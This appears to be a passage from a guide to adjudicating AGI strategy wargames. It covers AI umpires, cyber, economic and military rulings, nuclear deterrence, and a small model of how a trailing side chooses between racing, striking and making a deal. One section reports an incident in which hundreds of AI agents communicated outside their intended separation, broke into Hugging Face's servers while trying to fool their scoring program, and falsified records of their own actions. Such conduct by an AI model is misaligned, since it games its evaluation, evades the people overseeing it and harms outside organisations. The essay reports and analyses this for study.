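The experiment measures how much rulings vary, not whether they are right. Human umpires never ruled on the same actions, so nobody knows whether they would be more consistent than the AI judges. The scripted players couldn't react to a changed result, whereas in a live game one reversed ruling in turn two can alter every later order. All the data come from one exercise, and the judges saw less of the game than a human umpire would. Epstein founded the Long Game Project, the consultancy that built the exercise and sells wargames, and could profit if more people adopted these methods.

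Even so, the result supports giving any umpire of an AGI game a written starting figure. Players can dispute a bad figure if it is written down, but they can't dispute a judge's inconsistency because they see only one of the rulings the judge might have given.

### AI umpires in practice

Working AI umpires often decide outcomes without setting odds. In Snow Globe, the program Hogan and Brennen used to compare peaceful and warlike leaders, a language model called the control collects every player's plan and writes a story of what happens over the next month or year. A three-word instruction to include unexpected consequences makes it add events that no player ordered, such as riots or terrorist attacks. At its worst, the control repeats itself from turn to turn or invents plans that the players never submitted.

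Hogan and Brennen regard invention as essential, because an umpire has to make up results that nobody has written down. Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025), who tested the program with the CIA, call it "hallucination with purpose" in *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*. An umpire can reasonably invent a riot, but one that invents a team's orders has literally taken over its decisions, which is what Downes-Martin complains about. In an AGI game, the control might write that the American AI copied itself to foreign servers, and players could not tell whether this followed from the AI's profile or merely made a good story. The umpire can reduce the risk by having the model rule on each order separately, with a chance of success and a reason, and write the story only after the dice have settled the results.

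The choice of model can also bias a game. In Brennan and colleagues' tests, the small model Mistral 7B often steered towards negotiation even when it was playing a character who wouldn't, and the larger GPT-3.5 did so less. Those models were advising and playing, but a judge with the same leaning would favour players who negotiate. Epstein cites research showing that models favour text they recognise as their own, so when AI systems also play, the judge should run on a different model from the players.

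Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Shall We Play a Game?*, reviewed 100 recent works on AI in wargames and sorted games by how much freedom the players and the umpire each have. In Diplomacy, players bargain in ordinary language, but fixed rules settle the moves. Matlin and colleagues found that few people had tried to automate games in which both the players and the umpire are free, and warned that this freedom makes mistakes by language models more dangerous. Most AGI games give both this freedom. A designer who wants an AI judge can follow Diplomacy by letting players negotiate freely while restricting the judge to a set of cards and odds.

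Military colleges have mostly kept people in charge. At the US Army War College, according to its journal War Room, faculty hear each student team's plan and discuss the major results. A language model given the scenario and the teams' private instructions then writes the intelligence summary. When the moves lead to large-scale combat, the faculty decide who wins and the model works out the damage. This division suits an AGI game too, because the model does writing that would otherwise take time away from rulings.

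People may trust an AI's ruling too much. According to an article in War on the Rocks, players can question a human umpire's reasoning but often accept a model's answer as though its precision made it correct. An AI judge can also give reasons, but they don't always match how it reached its answer, so a persuasive explanation is weak evidence that the ruling is sound.

### Escalation that comes from the set-up

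In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported that AI players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) suspect the cause is the text that models learn from, which contains far more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about how crises end quietly.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result. They simulated a crisis between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute and let the AI players choose their own aims. The countries avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons, and both sides still found a way out of the crisis. Finally, they told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and it used nuclear weapons.

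They suggest that the objective, not the model's disposition, caused the escalation. However, they played only a few runs of each version, and their game also differed from Payne's because players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. To separate the explanations, they propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying only the objective and the form of the moves. More runs of an unchanged set-up wouldn't help, because a biased model repeats its bias every time.

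These experiments are about AI players, but an AI judge has just as many chances to escalate. It may decide that border guards open fire or that a break-in kills someone. Telling the judge to add unexpected consequences every turn will probably make a crisis keep getting worse, since most surprises in a crisis are bad. Organisers can test for this with Epstein's method by giving several judges the same player orders, having each write what happens next, and asking readers to rate how violent each version is without knowing which judge wrote it. Organisers should ask the judge whether orders succeed, and never ask it for tension or drama.

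League and Dawson noticed that the AI playing France in their Napoleonic games invaded Russia in 1812 whatever was happening in the game. An AI judge trained on a lot of writing about *AI 2027* might likewise rule that the leading AI turns on its makers in the autumn, because that is how the story usually goes.

### Choosing who rules

A single umpire with capability cards is usually enough for a class or a half-day workshop, where speed matters more than precision and a teacher can explain a questionable ruling in the discussion afterwards. Someone from another field should still be in the room and allowed to object to the umpire's rulings.

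A game meant to find out how experts think needs a human panel, because the experts' disagreements are part of what the organisers want to study. The panel doesn't have time to rule on every order. If a turn has 12 orders, the umpire might settle ten in a minute each and take two to the panel for five minutes each, for a total of 20 minutes. Those two should be the orders that could change the rest of the game, such as an attack that might put the leader behind, an act of war or the release of an untested AI. The designer should list these kinds of orders before play, or the umpire will tend to consult the panel on interesting rulings instead of important ones.

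Consistency matters most when the organisers want to compare conditions over many runs. An AI judge that adjusts written odds is a reasonable choice, provided the model stays the same and the condition is hidden from it. If the main result of each run depends on one ruling, then at Epstein's rates a judge that rules freely would reverse about three results in 20 if it ruled again, and a judge that starts from a rulebook would reverse about one. The organisers should repeat the whole set of runs with a judge from another developer, and have people rule on a sample without seeing the AI's answers.

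If officials may act on the findings, people should make the important rulings, and at least one of them should have had no part in designing the game. An AI judge is still useful as a second opinion. The umpire writes down an order's chance of success before looking at the AI's estimate. If the two differ by more than, say, 20 percentage points, the order goes to the panel. An umpire who saw the AI's estimate first would probably drift towards it, and the two opinions would no longer be independent.

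## Deciding the effects of cyber, economic and military uses

A panel with good capability cards can still misjudge the effects of the AI's work. An umpire may know that the American AI gets into guarded networks 30 per cent of the time, but not whether a break-in would make China lose its place in the race. Similarly, an AI that can do an accountant's job may not reduce the number of accountants in the economy, and a missile designed by an AI still has to be built. The umpire can use the same procedure for cyber, economic and military uses.

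### Six rulings instead of one

The umpire splits an order into six steps and rules on each in turn.

| Step | Cyberattack | Economic use | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Does the AI get into the network? | Can the company get chips, power and permission? | Can the force get within reach of its target? |
| Technical success | Does it break or copy what it came for? | Does the AI do the job reliably? | Does the plan or weapon work against an enemy who fights back? |
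| Strategic effect | Can the victim still do what it was doing? | Does enough output change for a government to care? | Does the result change who controls what? |
| Delay | When does the damage start, and how long does it last? | How long do building, approval and hiring take? | How long do building, testing and training take? |
| Detection | Who notices, and whom do they blame? | Do rivals see the investment? | Do rivals see the tests? |
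| Response | What do engineers and network operators do? | What do competitors, courts and unions do? | What countermeasures already exist? |

In the last step, the umpire decides only the routine responses of people no one is playing, such as engineers restarting the pumps, and leaves any retaliation to the players.

Suppose the umpire gives the attack on the Chinese data centre a 50 per cent chance of gaining access, a 60 per cent chance that the AI then damages the cooling, and a 50 per cent chance that China can't work out who did it. The Americans want to damage the site without being identified, and the chance of that is 15 per cent (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5). An umpire judging the whole attack at once might easily say 40 per cent, because it is easier to imagine the attack going well than to think of each point where it could fail.

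The separate figures also give the umpire four outcomes to narrate instead of two:

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| The AI doesn't get in | 50% |
| It gets in but does no damage | 20% |
| It does damage and China learns who was responsible | 15% |
| It does damage and China doesn't learn who was responsible | 15% |

The umpire rolls a twenty-sided die, needing 11 or more for access, 9 or more for damage and 11 or more for secrecy, and stops rolling for damage at the first failure. A failed attack needs its own chance of discovery, say 20 per cent. Without that risk, failure has no consequences and the American team will repeat the order every turn.

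Suppose the attack damages the site and shuts it down for a month. The Chinese company's research speed multiplier is 3, so it normally makes three months of ordinary progress in a month. The site holds 40 per cent of the company's computing capacity, and the company rents replacements for half of that, leaving it short of a fifth of its capacity. If research slows in proportion, the company loses 0.6 months of ordinary progress. The loss could reach three months if the site was doing the company's only large training run. Even that is small compared with the earlier example of a leader with a multiplier of 10, where the gap between the two sides grew by 21 months in a single turn, so the Americans would have risked a war for very little. An umpire who decided only that the attack succeeded, without estimating the lost progress, would probably have given them a much larger benefit.

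### Each chance assumes the earlier steps worked

Like the experts on a panel, an umpire working alone has to set each chance as if the earlier steps had succeeded. Forgetting this can cause a large error when nobody is sure how good the AI is. Suppose the experts think it equally likely that the American AI is formidable or mediocre:

| | Access | Damage | Secrecy | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
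| Formidable AI | 80% | 90% | 80% | 58% |
| Mediocre AI | 20% | 30% | 20% | 1% |
| Average | 50% | 60% | 50% | 29% |

The average chance of each step is the same as in the first example, but the average chance of all three succeeding is 29 per cent, nearly twice the 15 per cent that comes from multiplying the three averages. An AI that has got in is probably the formidable kind, so it will probably do damage too. The correct chance of damage after a successful entry is 78 per cent, and the chance of secrecy after both is 75 per cent. Here the umpire who guessed 40 per cent was closer than the one who multiplied.

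An umpire with a written profile of the AI avoids most of this problem, since the profile already settles which kind it is.

An umpire can also split an action into too many steps. If each of ten steps has a 90 per cent chance of success, the whole action has a 35 per cent chance, so an umpire who dislikes an order can defeat it by thinking of more things that might go wrong. The list of steps should be the same for every order and every team. For minor orders, the umpire can multiply the chances beforehand and roll once.

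### Cyber scores and contested dice

Intelligence Rising handles hacking much more simply. Each team has a cyber power score, and teams roll dice when one contests another's action. Suppose, as an illustration rather than the game's own rule, that each side rolls a six-sided die and adds its score, and the attacker needs the higher total to succeed. The attacker would succeed 42 per cent of the time with equal scores, 58 per cent with a one-point lead, 72 per cent with two points and 83 per cent with three.

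A contested dice roll takes seconds and accounts for the defender's investment, but it uses one number for every target. A team two points ahead has the same 72 per cent chance against a newspaper's website as against a missile base with no outside connections. The roll also doesn't determine whether a successful attack matters. An umpire who likes contested dice can use them to decide whether the attacker gains access, adjust the score for the target, and rule on the other steps separately.

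According to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, teams used cyber operations widely, mainly for espionage. A team trying to steal an AI can go after the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained system, or a secret about how to train it. Weights can run to terabytes of data, so a thief working over a network has to move them out without anyone noticing the traffic, and then needs enough chips to run them. A training secret may fit in an email, but it is useful only to a company that can do its own training. An umpire might give both thefts a 50 per cent chance of gaining access, then give the thief a 40 per cent chance of getting the weights out and an 80 per cent chance of getting the secret out, for overall chances of 20 and 40 per cent. Stolen weights let the thief catch up at once, but they go out of date. A stolen secret takes effect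 after the thief's next training run.

### What AI changes in a cyberattack

RAND has warned for some time that AGI could produce a cyber weapon nobody was ready for. In March 2025, RAND's Jim Mitre told a US Senate committee that a "decisive wonder weapon" might emerge suddenly (The Washington Times, 2025). Girven lists Cyber Surprise among the scenarios in the Day After AGI series. A designer who wants such a surprise still has to decide which of the six steps it improves.

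Cyberattacks have rarely had the broad, lasting effects people expected. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) gives three reasons: attackers could not confidently predict the effects of their operations, they had to work through complicated secrecy rules, and they had too few experts to run sophisticated attacks on a large scale. Sulmeyer expects AI to help mainly with the shortage of experts and to affect the other two problems less. In a wargame, the umpire should therefore let a better AI increase the number of attacks a team can run and the chances that each gains access and works technically. Strategic effects should increase less, because an attacker still can't rehearse on the victim's own systems.

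There is good evidence that the shortage of experts is easing. RAND researchers had found that the chatbots of 2025 gave people no statistically significant benefit on hacking tasks, and that people using them almost never finished the harder tasks. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that by April 2026 AI agents had made hacking skills available to people without special expertise. These tests had no active defenders, though, so they support a higher chance of success against a neglected server, but not against a site whose staff are watching for intruders.

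The war in Ukraine supports caution about the later steps. Russia successfully attacked the Viasat satellite network hours before its invasion in February 2022, but Ukraine kept fighting. In *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, predicted that cyber operations would support major wars without deciding them, reasoning that commanders prefer a missile whose effect they can predict. Bahrami and Chang (2026) argue instead, in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, that AI-enabled cyber operations now rival physical weapons. An umpire can leave that dispute open by ruling on each target separately, since an attack would hurt a water system with no manual controls more than an army with spare radios.

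### The Hugging Face attack as an anchor

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of AI agents breaking into a real organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated it at OpenAI's offices, with access to more than a thousand of the agents' records, for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them.

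The agents began communicating on the evening of 8 July. On the morning of the 10th they found working login details that someone had left exposed on the internet, and by the afternoon of the 11th they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. The steps of access and technical success therefore took less than three days, so an umpire with one-month turns can treat a break-in at a similar company as happening within one turn. But the servers gave the agents little help with their goal, which was to learn how the scoring worked. Activity fell sharply over the next two days, partly because of this and partly because many agents' runs had ended.

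The case should change how umpires handle detection more than any other step. The agents studied how to falsify the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7 per cent of the records they evaluated. Umpires should therefore give a team that investigates its own AI some chance of reading a false record, rather than assume, as they tend to, that an AI's owner can look up what it did.

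The case also adds the AI itself as a possible culprit, because nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack. A victim that traces an intrusion to an American company still doesn't know whether the American government, the company or the AI initiated it. In RAND's Robot Insurgency games, Smith and colleagues found that participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. The umpire could therefore replace the 50 per cent chance of secrecy with four results: China blames the right party (40 per cent), blames someone else (15 per cent), decides that an AI acted alone (15 per cent) or reaches no conclusion (30 per cent).

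### Defenders who also have AI

The Chinese company will also use its own AI to search its software for flaws. If the American AI has a 40 per cent chance of finding a flaw this turn, and the Chinese AI has a 50 per cent chance of finding and repairing the same flaw first, the American chance of having a usable flaw falls to 20 per cent. Two AIs with similar training will probably find similar flaws, so the defender's 50 per cent should go up if the two systems are closely related, and further if the Chinese team has stolen a copy of the American one. It should go down for a hospital or a water company that takes months to install repairs.

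Analysts disagree about whether AI helps cyber attackers or defenders more. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues that it favors defenders in state-sponsored operations, where the attacker wants a specific result from a specific system. Automated attacks make those operations less certain, and an attacker who brings in humans to guide them loses speed. In July 2026, CSIS ran an exercise with members of two US House committees, and its *Red Kraken* describes an AI attacker that moved on to whatever the defenders had left unprotected.

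Both can be right, because they concern different kinds of order. Suppose AI protects eight of a country's ten power stations and cuts an attacker's chance of success against each of those eight from 50 to 10 per cent. An attacker who needs to hit a particular protected station has a 10 per cent chance. An attacker who can accept any station will choose one of the two unprotected ones and still have a 50 per cent chance. A single defence score for the whole country would average out at 18 per cent, which is wrong in both cases. The order against the data centre names its target, so the figure for the better-defended target applies.

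Outcomes also depend on the skill of the people using the tools. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) describes an exercise in AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure in which NATO teams won narrowly, holding the systems in two of three scenarios. A German officer credited the Ukrainian teams with more creativity, stronger AI skills and a faster pace. An umpire can reflect this by letting a team use an action to train its defenders, for a lasting improvement in its odds.

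A country under heavy attack can also disconnect itself from the internet. About four hours into the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2026, the Iranian government shut down the internet nationwide. According to Lawfare, cyberattacks were probably not the only reason, since the regime does the same during protests, but such shutdowns may limit what cyber operations can achieve in a war. The umpire should offer the Chinese team this option, which would stop attacks that need a live connection, however capable the AI behind them. The umpire should also tell the team what it would lose, which might be half the country's AI research for as long as the shutdown lasts.

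### Economic ability and economic adoption

Even when AI can do a job, it won't do it until an employer decides to use it, and much of the economy also needs things that software can't supply. The umpire should keep separate figures for what AI could do and what people have given it to do. If AI can do 50 per cent of the country's accounting, and employers who do 20 per cent of the accounting have adopted it, AI does 10 per cent. If a new model can do 90 per cent next turn but adoption rises only to 25 per cent, AI's share of the accounting rises to about 23 per cent.

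Physical projects need delays in calendar time. These are starting values for an invented game:

| What the project needs | Delay | What AI speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| A large new power supply | 24 months | Planning, but not the delivery of turbines and cables |
| A new factory | 18 months; 36 for chips | Design and the programming of machines |
| A permit | 6 months | Paperwork, but not hearings or appeals |
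| A new law | 12 months | Drafting, but not votes |
| Workers with a new skill | 9 months | Training |

Suppose a team orders a robot factory. Without AI, the design takes 10 months, the permit 6, the building 18 and the power supply 24. The builders and the power company can work at the same time, so only the slower of the two counts, and the factory opens after 40 months (10 + 6 + 24). An AI that designs ten times faster saves nine months, less than a quarter of the total. If the team also pays for generators on site and gets power in 12 months, the building becomes the slower of the two and the factory opens after 25 months (1 + 6 + 18). Players should be able to pay to shorten a delay like this, as long as they have to work out which delay is holding them up.

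Job losses from automation may come in bursts. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90 per cent of the jobs lost to automation disappear in the first year of a recession. An umpire who removes the same number of jobs each turn would miss this, so it is better to keep a private count of jobs that AI could do but employers haven't cut. If the count has grown to 5 million since turn one when a player's trade embargo causes a recession, the umpire can remove most of those jobs within a year, leaving the government team with a sudden crisis.

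*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) covers 26 RAND economic games, played between April 2025 and May 2026, in which participants from government, business and civil society reacted to a crisis like that. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers fast enough to overwhelm existing safety nets. RAND's main conclusion is that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. The games are good evidence that experienced people can't name a tool that works fast enough, but not of how fast jobs will disappear, because the scenario's writers chose that speed.

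One of those tools is public spending, which depends on wages. Wenger (2026), in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, notes that taxes on labour supply two-thirds of US federal revenue. An umpire who gives the American government a bigger budget as soon as AI raises output may therefore be wrong, because revenue could fall if AI replaces workers.

### Explosive growth and bottlenecks

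Economists disagree about how much AI will raise growth, mainly because they disagree about which work will still need people. If AI and robots can do every kind of work, a country can spend its extra output on more AI and robots, which produce still more output, so growth keeps accelerating. If some necessary work still needs people, that work limits how much output can grow. For example, if AI does half of all work instantly and people do the other half at their old pace, output can only double, however good the AI becomes. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) turns these extremes into two scenarios, one in which AI remains a set of specialised tools that help workers, and one in which AI agents do tasks at least as well as people and can copy themselves.

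*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives an umpire more usable numbers. In its model, AI takes over a growing share of cognitive work, and displaced workers have to look for jobs in other occupations. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy grows 15 per cent a year, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. Typical answers in the paper's survey of American adults match a scenario between these two, with output 8 per cent higher and cognitive employment 4 per cent lower by 2030. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), the economists think the next year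 or two could reveal which path the economy is on.

These figures help check whether an umpire is being too generous. Growth of 15 per cent a year is 3.6 per cent in a three-month turn, and at that rate an economy takes five years to double. Leopold Aschenbrenner makes about the strongest published claims for superintelligence in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay in his *Situational Awareness* series, and he expects growth in the tens of per cent a year. At 30 per cent, doubling still takes more than two and a half years. An umpire who doubles the American government's budget two turns after AGI arrives assumes much faster growth than that. The same check doesn't apply to a single AI company, which can double its revenue in a year.

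The extreme scenario also shows how a boom can leave a government temporarily short of money. If labour's share of income fell suddenly from 60 to 45 per cent, total wages would drop by a quarter and, at 15 per cent growth, take a little over two years to recover. Taxes on profits would replace some of the lost revenue, but the government would have to support the unemployed in the meantime. Most AGI wargames end before wages would have recovered.

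Designers who don't want to choose between the modest and extreme figures can use each set in a separate run. If a run covers less than a year, the choice matters less than players expect, because adoption delays keep national output nearly the same under either set. The effects that appear within that time are on particular companies, share prices and people's fear of losing their jobs.

### Better plans and new weapons

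A team whose AI has just become superhuman will often claim that its armed forces are superhuman too. The umpire should ask whether the team's order uses equipment the country already has. If commanders trust it, an AI can improve supply routes, analyse satellite pictures and update the software in existing drones within a turn or two. This might allow 20 per cent more flights from the same aircraft, but any new aircraft would still have to be built.

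Suppose that, without AI, a new weapon needs 12 months of design, 18 of testing, 24 of production and 6 of training, or five years in all. An AI that does the design in two months cuts the total to 50 months. In an exercise like the AI Futures Project's, where superintelligence arrives nine months after the start, no major weapon that a team begins in turn one would reach its forces before the exercise ends. Cheap drones are an exception because existing factories can change a design within weeks. A wargame designer who thinks simulation will replace much of the testing can shorten that stage too, but should write down by how much before anyone asks for a weapon.

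*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) suggests that the US military use AI for mass, deception, mission command (letting junior commanders decide how to carry out their orders) and resilience against cyberattack. Much of the improvement in the last three can come from software and training, so the umpire can let them improve quickly. Mass means having large numbers of weapons, and the delays above limit how fast factories can produce them.

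*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) treats building advanced AI, using it in the armed forces and adopting it across the economy as separate contests. Umpires can score them separately too. If the American team leads in AI research but the Chinese team has more factories, China may field a slightly worse design sooner and in larger numbers.

### Nuclear deterrents

A player will eventually claim that the AI can disarm a nuclear rival. A nuclear deterrent works as long as enough weapons would survive an attack to make the attacker regret it. To defeat it, a country has to find the launchers and submarines, destroy nearly all of them at about the same time, and either stop the remaining missiles or block the order to fire them. A ruling that the AI can do this would change the game more than any other, so the umpire shouldn't base it on a general statement that the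 AI is superintelligent.

Aschenbrenner argues that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, and that superintelligence could upset deterrence, for example through missile defence. Mitre's testimony makes the weaker claim that a decisive weapon might emerge and favour whoever moves first. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* considers commonly proposed capabilities, including a fully disarming cyberattack and sensors that reveal where an enemy's nuclear weapons are. It accepts that these would change war dramatically, but argues that they would leave in place several of the limits on turning military strength into political results, and might make some of them worse.

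Burdette's advice to use AI for deception also counts against the strong claim, because the hiding side can improve too. A country with mobile launchers can use AI to plan their movements, run decoys and send false signals, so better sensors help the attacker only if they improve faster than the defender's methods of hiding.

An attack on nuclear launchers can also fail even when it is very likely to stop each one. Suppose the defender has 40 mobile launchers with one warhead each. The attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, and its missile defence stops 90 per cent of the warheads that survive. Each launcher then has a 1 per cent chance of landing a warhead. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one warhead lands is about 33 per cent (1 − 0.99⁴⁰), not counting any launched from submarines. If the failures are linked, for instance because one kind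 of decoy fools every sensor, complete success becomes more likely, but so does a failure in which most of the launchers survive.

None of the arguments that AI could disarm a nuclear power rests on a weapon that anyone has built or tested, so a sensible default is that nuclear deterrence holds. To overturn that default, a team should need separate cards for finding the enemy's nuclear weapons, destroying them and stopping any that survive. Each card should include a line of evidence and require time to build the equipment. A disarming cyberattack needs no factory, but the attacker can't test it on the real command system without giving it away, so the team ordering it should never learn the true odds of success. Organisers who want to study a world without nuclear deterrence should announce that in the briefing rather than let a die roll decide it during play.

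A rival's mistaken belief is especially dangerous here. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection produced with Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, considers whether the greatest dangers come in the ambiguous period before AGI. A Chinese team that reads of an American breakthrough in submarine detection may fear for its deterrent, and could strike first, even though the true detection rate is 5 per cent.

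### From AI capability to national power

After several turns of separate rulings, players will want to know who is winning. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, offers a way to answer. It starts from the premise that neither the United States nor China would gain dominance automatically by building AGI. The country would have to use it for specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and it would sometimes fail to do so. In the attack on the data centre, for example, the American team might have set its rival back further by persuading an ally to stop selling the rival spare parts.

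CNAS describes five ways AGI could shift power between the two countries: economic growth and productive capacity, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and political effects that follow from the rest. An umpire can track each on a sheet, updated at the end of every turn. The entries for the first three will mostly record the results of players' orders. No player orders a loss of control or a collapse in public support, so the umpire may never rule on these unless the sheet lists them.

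Suppose that by turn four the American team has automated a tenth of office work, put new software in its drones and hit the data centre. The growth line rises slightly, because most of the new capacity still lacks electricity. The military line rises for the drones but not for the missile that is 50 months away. The political line falls because a recession has brought on the delayed job losses and an election is two turns away. The president now has less power to use the American AI, although it is further ahead than it was in turn one. The umpire also rolls for loss of control, at odds based on how much unsupervised work the team has given its AI.

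## How umpires' assumptions lead players to race, strike or negotiate

By the middle of the game, the Chinese team is behind and must choose whether to keep racing, strike at the American AI or offer a deal. The players make this choice themselves, but they rely on what they have learned from the umpire's rulings about how strong the AI is, how often attacks work and whether anyone keeps a promise. If those rulings change, the same sensible players may choose differently.

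### A model of the follower's choice

A small model makes this easier to see. It is an illustration with invented numbers. It scores each option for the follower, the side behind in AI capability, on a scale where 1 means that it keeps its independence at no cost and 0 means that the leader can impose its will. The model has five inputs:

- d, the chance that the leader's AI proves decisive if nobody stops it
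- s, the chance that a strike stops an AI that would have been decisive
- c, the cost of striking, including any retaliation
- x, the cost of the concessions in a deal
- v, the chance that the deal holds

If the follower continues to race, it keeps its independence unless the leader's AI proves decisive, which happens with probability d, so racing is worth 1 − d. A strike saves the follower in a share s of the cases where it would otherwise have lost, but lowers its payoff by c whatever happens, so striking is worth 1 − d + sd − c. A deal holds with probability v and is then worth 1 − x. If it collapses, the follower is back in the race, so a deal is worth v(1 − x) + (1 − v)(1 − d) overall.

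The table uses s = 0.5, c = 0.3 and x = 0.2 throughout.

| Assumptions | Race | Strike | Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.1, v = 0.5 | 1 − 0.1 = **0.90** | 0.9 + (0.5 × 0.1) − 0.3 = 0.65 | (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.85 |
| d = 0.8, v = 0.5 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.20 | 0.2 + (0.5 × 0.8) − 0.3 = 0.30 | (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.2) = **0.50** |
| d = 0.8, v = 0.1 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.20 | 0.2 + (0.5 × 0.8) − 0.3 = 0.30 | (0.1 × 0.8) + (0.9 × 0.2) = 0.26 |

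Racing is the follower's best option in the first row, and would still be if v were 0.1. A deal is best in the second row and a strike in the third. The follower is equally brave and rational in all three, so an umpire who thinks treaties rarely last can turn a negotiation into a war without ever ruling on whether China attacks.

Compared with racing, a strike adds sd − c and a deal adds v(d − x). With the table's figures, a deal beats racing when d is above 0.2, but a strike does so only when d is above 0.6. If a deal has more than a one-in-four chance of holding, a strike is never the best option, even when the leader's AI is certain to be decisive.

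The odds of a successful strike matter just as much. If the umpire splits the strike into steps and arrives at 30 per cent instead of 50, a strike is never better than racing, because 0.3 × d can't exceed the 0.3 penalty for striking. If a generous umpire uses 80 per cent, a strike at d = 0.8 is worth 0.54, which is more than a deal with an even chance of holding.

Players don't see these figures, so they infer d from the briefing and from how fast the leader's AI improves, s from the attacks they have seen, and v from what happened to the last agreement. The ruling on the data centre in turn two can therefore affect whether there is a war in turn five.

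### What the model leaves out

The leader makes no decisions in this model, and the follower can't overtake it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing, and works out the costs at which each choice is in a state's own interest. A state that is ahead can pause from a position of strength, while one that is behind may cut corners to close the gap.

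States may also have two reasons to fight: to secure AGI's advantages or to deny them to a rival. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* considers both, but the small model covers only wars to deny a rival AGI's advantages.

A more serious omission is the danger that both sides share. Suppose AI built in a race has a 20 per cent chance of ruining everybody, and a deal that holds removes that danger. At d = 0.1, racing is now worth 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8), and a deal with an even chance of holding is worth 0.76 (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.72). The deal is now the better choice in a case where racing used to be best. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds dangers such as misuse and misalignment to a series of game models and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

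*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also includes a shared catastrophe but reaches a much grimmer result. It assumes that a leader whose AGI works as intended dominates everyone else completely, so the follower can't retaliate. It also assumes that one side's waiting doesn't make the catastrophe less likely. Under these assumptions, fear of disaster gives nobody a reason to hold back, whereas in a nuclear standoff the prospect of a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. An umpire who rolls for catastrophe at the same odds whatever the follower does has made the second assumption, perhaps without noticing.

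The small model also gives the follower a single moment to choose and known odds. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* criticises mutual assured AI malfunction, a doctrine in which each power tries to deter the other from racing by threatening to sabotage its AI. Intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A side that reached superintelligence before being attacked could also prevent the attack. Umpires can accidentally remove this uncertainty. If they announce in an inject that the American AI will be superhuman next turn, they give the Chinese team a deadline that a real government would not have.

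### How Intelligence Rising's games end

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising saw that trailing players attacked, agreements broke down and nobody waited for safety. For each outcome, the game has at least one rule that could have produced it.

| What players did | Rules that may have produced it |
|---|---|
| The follower attacked shortly before the leader finished its AI | Victory conditions; a fixed end to the session |
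| Teams broke agreements to slow down | Secret actions; the defection check |
| No team delayed deployment because of safety concerns | Victory conditions; the final safety roll |

According to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, in "quite a few" games the side behind in technology attacked to stop its rival from reaching the top of the technology tree. A team wins by getting far enough ahead, so a rival about to finish its AI may be about to win. For the follower, d is then close to 1.

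A known end time also makes attacking more attractive. If everyone knows that the session ends at five o'clock, a team that attacks at ten to five doesn't have to play through the retaliation. Suppose that reduces what a team loses by striking from 0.3 to 0.1. With d at 1, racing is worth nothing and a strike is worth 0.4, so a deal would need at least an even chance of holding to match the strike. The facilitators noticed that military force rarely played a major role before the endgame. Smaller losses from retaliation near the end would explain this, but so would growing fear of the leader's AI.

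Time pressure also hurt negotiations. Races often led to talks in the endgame, but teams usually failed to find terms that both states could accept. When they did rush to sign an agreement, it often collapsed into cyber or military conflict within minutes. Real governments may also start negotiating too late, but they would have more than a few minutes to write a treaty.

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. The facilitator could then run a defection check, asking each party in secret whether it would comply or try to cheat. Cheating was harder the more effort the parties had put into verification, but usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated anyway.

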